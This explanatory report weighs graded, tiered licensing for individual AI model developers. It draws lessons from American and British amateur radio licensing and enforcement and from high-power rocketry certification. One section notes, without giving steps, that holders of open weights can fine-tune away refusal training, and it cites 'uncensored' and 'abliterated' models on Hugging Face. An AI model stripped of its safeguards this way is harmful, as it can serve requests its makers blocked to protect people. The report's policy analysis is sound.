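# Graded licensing for individual and hobbyist AI model developers

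## What would a graded license for individual AI developers be, and whom would it cover?

A graded license is a permission that an authority grants in steps, called tiers. A person passes a test to gain certain privileges, then a harder test to gain more. Amateur radio operators in many countries are licensed this way. Americans who fly high-power rockets also move up through tiers, though private clubs give the tests. A graded license for AI would apply this system to individual developers, meaning people who train or modify AI models for themselves rather than for an employer, at home or on rented computers. A beginner might be allowed to adapt small models for private use, while someone on a higher tier could publish altered versions of powerful ones.

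Most writing on AI licensing concerns people other than hobbyist developers. AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argues against a plan to let only licensed companies and organizations build the most advanced models. *The AI Driver's Licence*, a proposal on the web forum LessWrong, would license people who use advanced AI. A hobbyist who alters a model at home falls somewhere between these two groups.

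### What an individual developer does

An AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training is the process that sets the weights. In rough terms, a language model is trained by having the program predict the next word or piece of a word in a text, compare the prediction with what actually comes next, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program repeats this many times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in the process.

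Anyone with a decent graphics card can train a small model from scratch, starting from random weights, but training the strongest models takes data centers. A hobbyist who wants a capable model therefore usually starts with a base model, which someone else has already trained. Most often this is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

Fine-tuning repeats the training steps on a smaller set of data, chosen to change what the base model does. The data might be a few thousand letters in one author's style, or conversations in a language the model handles badly. A variant that needs less computing leaves the original weights unchanged and trains an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that the program adds to them. Suppose one block of weights is a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. A common type of adapter expresses the change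 to that table as the product of two thin tables, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, so the developer trains about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 percent as many.

Merging combines the weights of two models with the same layout, in the simplest case by averaging each pair of corresponding weights, and needs no further training. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Both produce a new model but add little to total training compute.

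These steps accumulate as developers build on one another's models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) constructs family trees from the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. One language model from IBM had 146 descendants across five generations. Five of its eighteen direct offspring were fine-tunes and the rest were quantizations. Only two, both fine-tunes, had offspring of their own. A developer at the bottom of such a tree is building on the work of several strangers, which makes it hard to say which licensed developer should be responsible for the result.

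Companies commonly train their models to refuse harmful requests, and many add filters. Despite these safeguards, a person who has a model's weights can try to train it to stop refusing. There is clearly demand for such models. In fall 2026, the trending list on Hugging Face's *Models* page included an altered image generator with "Uncensored" in its name and about 2.2 million downloads. Another entry was labeled "abliterated," hobbyists' word for a model after someone has removed its tendency to refuse. Uploaders choose these names to advertise their models, so the names don't prove how the models will behave.

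The developer may keep the finished model private or publish it, usually by uploading the weights with a model card, a page that describes the model's uses and limits. About a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues examined had no card.

A license in the sense used here, like a driver's or amateur radio license, is permission that an authority grants to a named person, without which the act is unlawful. Software developers also use "license" for the copyright terms that a maker attaches to a model, which are a private agreement and require no test. Those terms still offer a small hint about compliance. Laufer and colleagues found that they drift from restrictive toward permissive as one model descends from another, sometimes departing from the parent model's terms.

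### Forms of permission, from lightest to heaviest

A state can regulate a hobby with lighter tools than a license. The lightest is an exemption, where the law regulates an activity but not its small or private forms. For example, an American adult may brew a limited amount of beer at home for the household without filing the federal paperwork required of a commercial brewery.

License by rule adds conditions. A regulation gives permission to everyone who follows its rules, and nobody has to apply. The small walkie-talkies that American families take camping are licensed this way. Buyers may transmit immediately, provided the radio is an approved type and they don't modify it.

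Under registration, people must tell an authority who they are or what they are doing, but they do not need its approval. In Britain, someone who regularly sells home-baked cakes must register as a food business with the local council, and the council cannot refuse.

Certification is proof of competence from a club or other private body. For example, a dive shop will normally ask for a training agency's card before filling a scuba tank, often without being legally required to. Certification becomes binding on everyone once a statute requires it, or once the sellers of something essential to the hobby do.

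The strictest form is a license that requires a test, such as a driver's license. The state tests the applicant, issues the license in that person's name, requires a further test for driving a heavy truck, and can revoke the license. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*, by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American radio regulator, describes a license as "both a grant of privileges and the imposition of responsibilities."

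A legislature can mix these forms. It could exempt private experiments, ask people who publish to register, and reserve tests for the few who work on the most capable models. It also has to decide which act needs a license. Lawfare, writing about frontier companies, notes that a regime could require a license before development begins or only for deployment, and could license the owners of AI hardware separately from developers. This choice matters for individuals because a license to train would regulate what they do alone on private machines. Licensing only publication would avoid this, but it would miss anyone who alters a model without sharing it.

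### How many people and models

There seems to be no count of individual developers, but there are counts of models. Hugging Face hosted over 300,000 models in August 2023, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), and its own counter showed 3,192,960 in fall 2026. The total rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to Hugging Face's summer report, as cited by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). That is about 2,500 new models a day.

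The former FCC chairman puts the commission's licenses at more than three million, for everything from television to amateur radio, and calls this perhaps the largest federal licensing program. An authority that licensed every public model would need a program that large on its first day, so a workable license would almost have to be issued to the person rather than to each model.

The number of people a graded license would cover is much harder to estimate. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users in its spring survey of open models, but that figure includes every account holder, even those who only download models or who work for companies. Nor is it a firm upper limit, since nobody needs an account to train a model.

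The data separate individuals from companies only for downloads. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day, excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads, and sorted the makers by type. The shares of downloads were as follows:

| Maker of the model | 2022 and earlier | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
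|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Nonprofits | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |

Models from individuals now draw about as many downloads as models from companies, but download totals are a poor guide to how many hobbyists there are, because one account can draw a large share. Excluding downloads of models more than a year old, a single account named Bingsu took 5.3 percent of all downloads over the whole period, compared with Google's 6.5 percent.

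Much of this activity also involves little or no training. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing layer of intermediaries who quantize, adapt and repackage other people's base models. Three such groups (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for more than 22 percent of recent downloads. A license that covered only training would miss much of what they do.

Most uploaded models have few downloads. Hugging Face's spring survey says that about half of the models on its site have fewer than 200. Its summer report, as relayed by 华尔街见闻, puts the share at 85.6 percent and adds that 1.5 percent of models account for 99.2 percent of downloads. The two reports presumably counted differently. Longpre and colleagues found that 2,875 models drew 49.6 percent of downloads. Hugging Face's spring survey attributes that same share to 200 models, apparently by mistake, since 200 is the number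 the researchers sampled for each week. On any of these figures, an exemption for models with few users would free most hobbyists from the scheme, but it would also free someone who built a dangerous model and shared it with only a few people.

Public repositories lack much of the information a licensing authority would want. These numbers exclude models that their makers never upload. One person can hold several accounts, and a company engineer can post under a personal one. Software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories in September 2026, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 about Hugging Face's fall report. Longpre and colleagues chose not to identify individual users' countries, to protect privacy, so their data cannot show how many users fall under any one government's jurisdiction. The standard record fields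 that Laufer and colleagues describe include a model's task, copyright terms and parent model, but not its training compute.

The line between a person and an organization is also blurry. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) opens with a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. A scheme for individuals would have to leave out such small groups or treat them like companies, and neither option seems right.

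### Five questions for any scheme

Whether graded permission can work depends on conditions that differ from one hobby to the next. Five questions bring them out.

1. Is there a measurable quantity that tracks harm? Radio has transmitter power. Rocketry has total impulse, a motor's average thrust multiplied by its burn time, in newton-seconds. For AI the usual candidate is training compute, but adapters and merges already suggest trouble, because they can change a model while using very little of it.

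2. Can anyone see a breach? Other people can hear an unlawful radio transmission and watch a rocket go up. Fine-tuning on a home computer gives the neighbors nothing to notice. AI as Normal Technology objects to licensing in general that malicious actors "can simply ignore the licensing requirements," and the objection is strongest where nobody is in a position to catch them.

3. Can anyone control the supply of materials? A rocket flier has to get large motors from somewhere, and the seller can ask for a certificate. An individual developer needs computing power, data and, usually, a base model. Base models that matter are fairly few: Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, take about 1,500 mainline open models to be the foundation of the whole ecosystem, and *Moderating Model Marketplaces* calls Hugging Face a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy. Against that, a great many copies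 are already in circulation. 凤凰网 reports more than 170,000 models derived from Qwen, the open-weight family of the Chinese company Alibaba.

4. Is the harm local and bounded? A rocket comes down within some distance of the pad, and interference stops when the operator switches the transmitter off. Once other people have downloaded a model, its maker can delete the original without recalling a single copy.

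5. Does the community have a reason to police itself? Radio amateurs share a limited set of frequencies, so one careless operator spoils the hobby for others. Rocket fliers share launch sites, and a bad accident can cost a whole club its field. One person's harmful model does not stop anybody else's from working. Developers would have a motive to restrain each other mainly if they expected lawmakers, or the site that hosts them all, to answer one person's misconduct with rules for everyone.

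## How does amateur radio grade its licenses, and are the rules kept?

Radio amateurs, or hams, talk to one another without pay by voice, Morse code and digital signals. They have held government licenses for more than a century, the longest record of any graded hobby license. In the United States, the FCC now grants new licenses in three classes: Technician, General and Amateur Extra.

### The exams

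A beginner takes a 35-question multiple-choice test for the Technician class and needs 26 right answers. The General test has the same length and pass mark. The Extra test has 50 questions and requires 37 right answers, so all three pass marks are about 74 percent. None of the tests has a practical component. A candidate for a higher class must also have passed the tests below it.

The questions and answers are public. Each test draws on a pool at least ten times its length, and a committee of the examining bodies revises each pool every four years. The newest Technician pool took effect on July 1, 2026, more than six months after the committee released it, according to *Recent News* from the American Radio Relay League (ARRL), the national association of amateurs. A candidate with a good memory can therefore pass by memorizing the pool. Doing so still teaches them useful facts, since many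 of the questions are about where a person may transmit or how to avoid a shock.

Amateurs test each other, with at least three volunteer examiners supervising each session. The FCC requires examiners to hold a high enough license for the test they give, so a General can give the Technician test, but only an Extra can give the Extra test. A coordinating body such as ARRL accredits the examiners and sends the results to the FCC, which then issues a ten-year license and a call sign, the short code that identifies the station on the air. Amateurs can renew the license without taking another test.

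### What each class may do

The classes differ mainly in which frequencies a person may use. Signals between 3 and 30 MHz, the shortwave range, can bounce off the upper atmosphere and cross oceans. Signals above 50 MHz usually fade out not far past the horizon. Every class open to newcomers has the same bands from 50 MHz up, so passing a higher exam mainly lets a person transmit farther. The table totals the shortwave ranges available in the Americas under eCFR's *Authorized frequency bands* (2026), the federal government's online text of the rule.

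| Shortwave band | Technician | General | Amateur Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 75 meters | 75 kHz | 275 kHz | 500 kHz |
| 40 meters | 100 kHz | 225 kHz | 300 kHz |
| 20 meters | none | 250 kHz | 350 kHz |
| 15 meters | 175 kHz | 350 kHz | 450 kHz |
| 10 meters | 500 kHz | 1,700 kHz | 1,700 kHz |
| Four smaller bands | none | 265 kHz | 265 kHz |
| Total | 850 kHz | 3,065 kHz | 3,565 kHz |

Passing the General test more than triples the shortwave spectrum a Technician can use. In practice the gain is larger, because Technicians may use only Morse code in their parts of the 80-, 40- and 15-meter bands. Passing the Extra test adds just 500 kHz, about 16 percent, though this includes frequencies that long-distance operators prize.

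Power plays a much smaller part in the grading. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transmitter power standards* cap every amateur station at 1,500 watts, measured at the peaks of the signal, and require operators to use the minimum power the contact needs. Technicians are limited to 200 watts, but only in their shortwave segments. On the popular 2-meter band, a new Technician may run the same 1,500 watts as a veteran Extra.

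Licensed amateurs must also register with the Utilities Technology Council, a trade association, before using the two lowest amateur bands, near 136 and 472 kHz (ARRL, 2022). Electric companies send control signals along power lines at similar frequencies, and the registration lets the companies check for a conflict.

Britain grades amateur radio licenses largely by transmitter power. Ofcom, the communications regulator, issues Foundation, Intermediate and Full licenses to people who pass exams run by the Radio Society of Great Britain, which keeps its question bank private. Foundation holders may use most of the shortwave bands, but only at low power. In February 2024 Ofcom raised the general limits from 10 to 25 watts for Foundation, from 50 to 100 for Intermediate and from 400 to 1,000 for Full, though lower limits remain on some bands. It also let Foundation holders design and build their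 own transmitters; before, they had to use commercial equipment or kits. Existing license holders didn't have to take another test to benefit from these changes.

A British beginner can call New York on 20 meters with 25 watts. An American beginner may not transmit on that band but may use 60 times that power on 2 meters. Physics probably doesn't require either set of limits, since neither country's airwaves seem to be worse off without the other's.

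### Who drew the lines, and why

Congress first required amateurs to hold licenses in the Radio Act of 1912, passed four months after the *Titanic* sank. The act confined private stations to wavelengths of 200 meters or less (frequencies above about 1.5 MHz) and limited their input power to one kilowatt, or half that near a naval or military station. The wavelength limit followed the best technical opinion of the day, which held that long waves traveled farthest, so the amateurs' part of the spectrum looked worthless. That opinion was wrong, and within about a decade amateurs were using short waves to reach across the Atlantic.

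The slices reserved for higher classes have a different origin. From 1953, General license holders had every operating privilege that Extras had, so passing the harder exam brought little beyond prestige. In 1963 ARRL asked the FCC to restore a reward for skill. The FCC adopted the resulting policy, "incentive licensing," in 1967 and phased it in over the following two years. Generals lost parts of the shortwave bands and could regain them only by passing harder tests. They had been using those frequencies lawfully for years, and many blamed ARRL. Adding tiers to an activity after people have taken it up risks similar resentment.

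Volunteer examining began as a way to save money. FCC staff used to give most of the tests. A 1982 law let the agency accept volunteers' help, and volunteers took over from 1984. This may be the cheapest part of the scheme to copy, but it depended on many existing license holders being willing to give up their free time.

An international treaty long required countries to test amateurs in Morse code before letting them use shortwave. An older text of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transmitter power standards* sets a power limit for Technicians who had earned telegraphy credit under the international requirements. In 1991 the FCC opened a Technician license without Morse, valid only on higher frequencies, where the treaty did not require the test. A world radio conference in 2003 let each country decide whether to keep the test. Britain dropped its test that year, and the FCC abolished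 the last American one in February 2007. For decades, the requirement had kept thousands of people who understood radio well off shortwave, though by then skill in Morse had little to do with preventing harm.

Some of the rules do follow from physics. Two stations on one frequency garble each other at any receiver that picks up both, so somebody has to divide up the spectrum and keep signals within their allotted width. Power affects how far the trouble spreads. It also affects exposure to radio energy, which can heat body tissue. Far enough from an antenna, the power passing through each square meter is roughly

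S = PG / (4πd²),

where P is the transmitter's average power, G is the antenna's gain (how strongly it concentrates energy in one direction) and d is the distance. The FCC's exposure limit for the general public between 30 and 300 MHz is 2 watts per square meter. With a simple dipole antenna, for which G is about 1.64, a continuous 1,500-watt signal meets that limit about 10 meters away. At 25 watts the distance is about 1.3 meters. Reflections from the ground can push both figures up, and the pauses in ordinary conversation bring them down.

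The formula identifies the quantity a regulator should watch, but the safe distance grows smoothly with the square root of power, so there are no natural thresholds. Regulators picked 25, 100 and 1,500 watts because those numbers were round, customary or acceptable to the people involved. The case for a tiered frequency plan is weaker still, since a clumsy operator does no more damage at 14.16 MHz, where only Extras may transmit, than at 14.23 MHz, where Generals may too.

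Many of the other rules result from diplomacy. The 40-meter band is 300 kHz wide in the Americas and 200 kHz wide in Europe. On the 472 kHz band the limit is 5 watts of radiated power, but ARRL's chart gives 1 watt for the part of Alaska within 496 miles of Russia. Visitors who hold a license under CEPT, the European mutual-recognition agreement, can use an Extra's frequencies in the United States without taking an American test.

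### How many amateurs, and how many penalties

The FCC's database held 735,304 active individual licenses on April 10, 2026, according to ARRL's *FCC License Counts* (2026). Technicians made up 49 percent, Generals 25 percent and Extras 21 percent. The rest held Advanced or Novice licenses, two old classes that the FCC renews but no longer issues.

The total has fallen slightly since the end of 2018, when it was 755,430 according to ARRL's *US Amateur Radio Population Grows Slightly in 2018* (2019). Over the same period, the number of Extras rose by about 10,500 and the number of Technicians fell by about 22,700. Upgrading appeals to some people, but nearly half of all licensees remain in the lowest class.

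Many of those licensees are probably no longer on the air. *U. S. Amateur Radio Data*, a hobbyist's statistics site, describes a mailing in August 2016 to 238 people whom the FCC listed as active. The post office returned 62 of the letters, or 26 percent, and a look at the names suggested that most of the addressees had died. The sample is small, and some may have moved. Still, a ten-year license with no test at renewal will keep some people listed for a while after they die, so any rate of violations per licensee will be lower than the rate among people still on the air.

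Enforcement starts with other amateurs. After the FCC closed several regional offices and cut its field staff, it proposed what became the Volunteer Monitor program, which replaced an older volunteer corps in 2020. ARRL's *Volunteer Monitor Program* describes a formal agreement under which ARRL trains and vets volunteers, who listen to the bands and collect evidence. The monitors can commend good operating and correct bad operating, but their advisory notices carry no penalty. ARRL refers flagrant cases to the FCC, which gives them priority over ordinary complaints.

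Their reports contain the best evidence on whether people respect the boundaries between classes. According to ARRL's *July Volunteer Monitor Program Report Released* (2021), Technicians in six towns received notices in July 2021 for using FT8, a popular digital mode for weak signals, on frequencies closed to their class. Generals in Florida and Maryland had operated in the Extra part of the 20-meter band. Technicians were still receiving notices for this use of FT8 in July 2025.

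A contest in March 2021 led to a larger batch of advisories. This Week in Amateur Radio's *April 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report Released* reports that 21 operators in 14 states received them after contacting the same two stations. Their type of voice signal occupies a few kilohertz below the frequency shown on the dial, and they had tuned so close to 7.125 MHz, the bottom of the American voice segment, that their signals extended below it. This looks far more like carelessness in the rush of a contest than defiance.

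In a sterner case from the same report, the FCC told a General-class licensee in Pennsylvania that it would hold up his renewal while it reviewed monitors' complaints. He withdrew the application and so lost the right to transmit. An authority that licenses named people can apply this pressure without proving anything in court, at least to those who care about keeping their licenses.

Formal FCC action against amateurs is rare. In the first quarter of 2013, the FCC took 23 enforcement actions, in addition to two fines of $10,000 and $25,000, according to ARRL's *FCC Announces Enforcement Actions for January-March 2013* (2013). Some of the 23 did not involve licensed amateurs, but even if all of them had, that pace would be about one action a year for every 8,000 of today's licensees. Enforcement seems to have become rarer since. *FCC Enforcement Actions*, by Bob Witte, who teaches licensing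 classes, lists seven actions from June 2022 to May 2024 involving amateur radio and neighboring services. Only three were against licensed amateurs, and two of those concerned the same man. The list is not complete, but Witte thinks that a case usually has to become a big nuisance before the FCC acts, and that anyone who slips once or twice is "highly unlikely to be cited."

The cases since then fit that description:

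- ARRL's *FCC Issues Notice of Violation for Unauthorized One-Way Transmissions* (2025) reports a notice to a licensed amateur in Florida for alleged one-way transmissions and for refusing to let agents inspect the station. Six months had passed since the agents located the signal.
- In Pittsburgh, agents traced interference on an ambulance dispatch channel to an amateur's home, where a handheld radio was transmitting, according to This Week in Amateur Radio's *FCC Warns Pittsburgh Amateur Radio Operator for 911 Interference* (2026). The county had complained.
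- A California amateur faced a proposed fine of $24,000 for allegedly playing recordings over a club's scheduled on-air meeting and failing to give a call sign, as This Week in Amateur Radio's *Ham Operator Faces Fine for Disruptions to WARFA Net* relates. The FCC had received numerous complaints.
- The FCC's *Notice of Unlicensed Operation* (2026) went to a man near Los Angeles who, according to the agency, had no amateur license but was transmitting on an amateur frequency. Licensed amateurs complained, and agents took bearings on the signal until they had found the house. They also heard the operator announce, "Jack is back."

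The FCC focuses largely on problems outside amateur radio, such as pirate broadcasters, who run unlicensed stations for the general public. Congress passed a law against them in 2020, and the FCC now carries out planned sweeps for them in the worst-affected cities. In fiscal 2025 it issued six fines and proposed ten more for pirate broadcasting alone. The agency's staffing may be recovering a little, since ARRL shared a job posting for seven new field agents in February 2026.

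### The Idaho wildfire fine

The best-documented recent penalty was against a holder of the highest grade of license. Jason Frawley of Lewiston, Idaho, held an Extra license and ran a radio communications company with nine commercial licenses, according to ARRL's *FCC Proposes Record $34,000 Fine for Alleged Interference and Unauthorized Transmissions* (2022).

On July 17 and 18, 2021, aircraft fought a 1,000-acre fire in the national forest outside Elk River, Idaho. The US Forest Service and the state directed them by radio on 151.145 MHz, a government frequency that no class of amateur license allows its holder to use. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2025), someone calling himself "comm tech" broke in to advise the crews of hazards at a radio relay site on a nearby butte. He also said he was at the Elk River airstrip. On the second afternoon, the man in charge of fire operations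 left the fire, drove to the airstrip, found Frawley there and told him to stop.

Four days later Frawley admitted to a Forest Service agent that he had made the transmissions. In June 2022 the FCC proposed a fine of $34,000. It added its standard fines of $10,000 for unauthorized operation and $7,000 for interference, then doubled the total because the conduct lasted two days.

In his reply, Frawley conceded that he had no right to use the frequency but contested nearly everything else. He said he had transmitted six times, not eight, and that the exchanges, including the firefighters' answers, lasted less than a minute in total. He also said that he had been trying to help, had a clean record, and could not afford the fine. The FCC rejected each point. The number of transmissions made no difference because the FCC was charging by the day. "Willful" interference required only that he meant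 to transmit, whatever his motive. Good faith could reduce a fine only when someone had tried to obey the rules. The commissioners accepted that his finances, taken alone, could support a reduction, but decided that the danger to the crews outweighed them.

The FCC adopted the order in December 2024 and released it the following month, nearly three and a half years after the fire. One commissioner, Nathan Simington, dissented. Radio World's *Simington Dissents Are Due to Concern Over FCC's Forfeitures* explains that he was voting against all FCC fines because a recent Supreme Court ruling had made him doubt that the agency could still impose them, so his dissent had little to do with Frawley.

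The Supreme Court answered that doubt in June 2026, when it upheld the FCC's procedure by eight votes to one in a case brought by telephone companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T*. The ruling also shows that such a fine has little force by itself. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026), the statute lets a person who receives one do nothing until the Justice Department sues, and the court must then try the matter afresh. The Justice Department may well decide that a $34,000 fine against one hobbyist is not worth a lawsuit.

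Frawley had presumably passed every test the scheme has, and he knew the frequency was not his to use, so more training would hardly have helped. He was caught because the people he interrupted could hear him and because he told them where he was.

### Good conduct, or little looking?

The number of penalties depends on how many people break the rules, how many of them are noticed, and how many of the noticed cases the authority pursues. A hundred penalties a year could mean a hundred offenders, all caught, or ten thousand with one in a hundred caught. The FCC has changed its enforcement, which also affects the count. If it closes offices and then records fewer violations, the drop doesn't show whether amateurs' behavior has changed.

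Relying on complaints also distorts the picture of compliance. The Idaho, Pittsburgh and Los Angeles cases all began when someone's communications were disrupted. Breaches that bother nobody, such as a Technician using a General-class frequency, rarely reach the FCC, although the monitors find them easily when they listen. A distant listener has almost no way to tell when an operator breaks the minimum-power rule by running 1,500 watts where 50 would do.

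Most amateurs probably comply anyway. Operators must give their call signs at least every ten minutes during a contact, and anyone can look up a call sign to find its owner's license class. Listeners can therefore identify a person who uses the wrong part of a band under a real call sign. Amateurs also have an interest in protecting the frequencies they share. But these pressures work on people who identify themselves, and do little to restrain someone who never got a license. Sellers don't have to ask for a license before handing over a transmitter. The main control on equipment is a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2015) that requires certification of certain power amplifiers. The rule applies to manufacturers and grew out of abuse on citizens band, the short-range radio service that Americans took up in the 1970s.

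Researchers could get a better measure fairly easily by recording randomly chosen hours on the bands, looking up every call sign they heard and counting how many belonged to someone outside the permitted class. Nobody seems to have published such a survey. It would miss operators who gave no call sign or a false one, whom researchers would have to track down with a direction finder.

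## How does high-power rocketry grade its fliers, and are the rules kept?

High-power rockets are those too heavy or too powerful to count as models. In the United States, no government agency tests the people who fly them. Two private clubs do, the National Association of Rocketry (NAR), founded in 1957, and the Tripoli Rocketry Association. They issue certificates at three levels, based mainly on the total impulse of the motor. Unlike radio dealers, who don't have to ask customers for a license, sellers of large rocket motors should ask for a certificate, and much of the American scheme depends on that check.

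### The letter scale

Every hobby motor has a letter that gives its range of total impulse. An A motor delivers up to 2.5 newton-seconds, and each letter after it doubles the maximum: 5 for B, 10 for C and so on, up to 160 for G, 320 for H and 640 for I. For the nth letter of the alphabet, the maximum is

2.5 × 2ⁿ⁻¹ newton-seconds.

O, the fifteenth letter and the highest that a club certificate covers, reaches 40,960.

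A motor that pushes with an average force of 200 newtons for 3 seconds has a total impulse of 600 newton-seconds. That is above the limit for H and below the limit for I, so it is an I motor and the flier needs Level 1. The maker would label it I200, the letter followed by the average thrust. A motor that pushed half as hard for twice as long would have the same letter.

Impulse matters because it largely determines how fast a rocket of a given weight will go. If the I200 lifts a 4-kilogram rocket, gravity takes back about 39 of the 200 newtons. Ignoring air resistance and the weight of the burned fuel, the speed when the motor stops is about

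(200 − 39) × 3 / 4 ≈ 121 meters per second,

or 270 miles per hour. The rocket then carries about 29,000 joules of energy. For comparison, the National Association of Rocketry's *Safety in Sport Rocketry* (2013), a training briefing for safety officers, puts a bullet from a .357 Magnum at about 750 joules.

The energy at landing depends more on the rocket's weight and parachute. According to the same briefing, a 40-pound rocket descending under an open parachute at 30 feet per second carries 759 joules, so even a successful flight can end with as much energy as that bullet. The motor's letter indicates how bad a failure could be, but not how likely the flier is to pack the parachute correctly.

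### What each level demands

| Level | Motors | Maximum total impulse | Written exam | Flight and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H, I | 640 N·s | None | One witnessed flight |
| 2 | J, K, L | 5,120 N·s | Multiple choice | One witnessed flight |
| 3 | M, N, O | 40,960 N·s | No further exam | Earlier Level 2 flights, design review, one witnessed flight |

Level 1 certification includes a practical test, which American amateur radio lacks. The National Association of Rocketry's *Level 1 HPR Certification Procedures* requires candidates to be at least 18 and to build the rocket themselves. Before the flight, they answer questions about its construction and stability. Club members unrelated to the candidate then watch the launch in person, not on video, and inspect the rocket afterward. The rocket usually passes if it could fly again without repair. Tripoli Rocketry Association's *Level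 1 Certification* sets a similar test and fails any rocket that lands faster than 35 feet per second.

Level 2 adds the written exam. The National Association of Rocketry's *Level 2 HPR Certification Procedures* require candidates to answer correctly 35 of 40 questions on regulations, motor labels, range safety and rocket stability. Someone who fails may try another version immediately, but must wait a week after a second failure. The questions come from a published pool of 100, two and a half times the length of the test. In American amateur radio the pool is at least ten times the length of the test, so the rocketry pool is much easier to memorize. Harvey Mudd College's *Level 2 Certification Exam*, a page for an engineering course, tells students that "It's best just to memorize the answers."

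At Level 3 the clubs examine the design as well as the flight. Tripoli Rocketry Association's *Level 3 Certification* requires the candidate to choose two members of its technical panel and send them drawings, a parts list, a wiring diagram and computer simulations of the flight. First-time candidates may not start building until both reviewers approve, and must already have made three successful flights on Level 2 motors, at least two of them with electronics that released the parachute. The new rocket must carry two fully separate electronic recovery systems, each with its own battery, so that the rocket does not fall at full speed if one fails.

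The National Association of Rocketry's *High Power Rocketry Certifications* describes the certification program as a measure of a flier's ability to avoid gross errors. It calls the program "not foolproof" and warns that one good flight doesn't guarantee consistent safety. A certificate stays valid as long as its holder remains a member, and a lapsed member can get it back on request after rejoining.

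### The public rules

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which controls American airspace, sorts amateur rockets into its own three classes. According to the eCFR, a Class 1, or model, rocket uses no more than 125 grams of slow-burning propellant and weighs no more than 1,500 grams. It must be made of paper, wood or breakable plastic, with no substantial metal parts. Class 2, or high-power, covers all other rockets with a total impulse of up to 40,960 newton-seconds. Anything above that is Class 3, or advanced high-power.

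Class 1 rockets can generally fly without the FAA's permission. Class 2, which covers all three club levels, requires advance authorization, which the FAA grants for a launch at a particular place and time rather than for a flier. The National Association of Rocketry's *Safety in High Power Rocketry* (2017) advises clubs to apply more than 45 days ahead and notes that one authorization can last a year. Fliers may not launch into cloud, and they need special permission to fly at night or within five nautical miles of an airport.

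Fire codes can give the clubs' certificates legal force. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private standards body, publishes NFPA 1122 for model rockets and NFPA 1127 for high-power ones, and each code is binding where a state or local government adopts it. Hobbyists have a large say in the codes. The National Association of Rocketry says two of its representatives sit on the committee that revises them, alongside people from Tripoli, motor manufacturers, insurers, testing laboratories and enforcement agencies.

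Together these rules draw several lines, some of which fall close together without quite matching:

| Quantity | Line | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Propellant in one motor | 62.5 g | Federal explosives permit, until 2009 |
| Propellant | 125 g | FAA authorization; club Level 1 |
| Weight of the rocket | 1,500 g | FAA authorization; club Level 1 |
| Average thrust | 80 N | Club Level 1 |
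| Total impulse of a single motor | 160 N·s | Club Level 1 |
| Total impulse of a single motor | 640 N·s | Club Level 2 |
| Total impulse of a single motor | 5,120 N·s | Club Level 3 |
| Total impulse of the rocket | 40,960 N·s | FAA Class 3 |

The modern propellant in most large motors yields very roughly 2 newton-seconds per gram, so a motor with 100 grams of it would have a total impulse of about 200 newton-seconds, which makes it an H motor. In a light cardboard rocket, it could fly as Class 1, without the FAA's authorization, but the flier would still need Level 1 certification. Before 2009, the buyer would also have needed a federal explosives permit.

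### Where the numbers came from

The oldest rules were a response to injuries. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, many American teenagers tried to build rockets. Some packed homemade fuel into metal pipes, and explosions maimed or killed a number of them, though there seems to be no reliable count. NASA's *Model Rocket Safety* still warns that students are killed and maimed every year while mixing their own fuel.

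A safer form of the hobby had appeared earlier in 1957. Orville Carlisle, who owned a shoe store in Nebraska, had designed a light model rocket with a replaceable motor. He sent samples to G. Harry Stine, an engineer who had worked at the White Sands missile range, and Stine later founded NAR. Fliers would buy factory-made motors, build the rest from light materials and follow a short safety code.

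The rule against metal parts dates from this period and makes physical sense, since a bursting metal tube throws out fragments. Buying motors instead of making them also moved the most dangerous step out of the home, though it did not remove the danger. *Four employees killed, one injured in flash fire*, a record from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, describes a March 1998 accident at a toy rocket motor maker.

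The 62.5-gram limit has a much weaker basis in hazard. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) traced its history in a Federal Register rule, *Commerce in Explosives* (2006). In 1981 the bureau exempted toys containing a "small charge" of propellant from the explosives laws. It defined a small charge using a limit of 62.5 grams, in keeping with fire-code guidelines and with a consumer-safety regulation that NAR and Estes Industries, a maker of model rockets, had requested. A limit meant for children's toys thus became the point at which adults needed an explosives permit. The 125-gram limit is exactly twice as high, so it may well have come from the same number.

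ATF kept the exemption limit where it was partly for convenience. It calculated that more than 1.5 million people had bought small rocket motors in 2004, while only about 8,000 people and firms held explosives permits. Requiring all those buyers to apply for permits would have overwhelmed the bureau's staff. ATF estimated that the exemption covered more than 90 percent of the motors sold to hobbyists.

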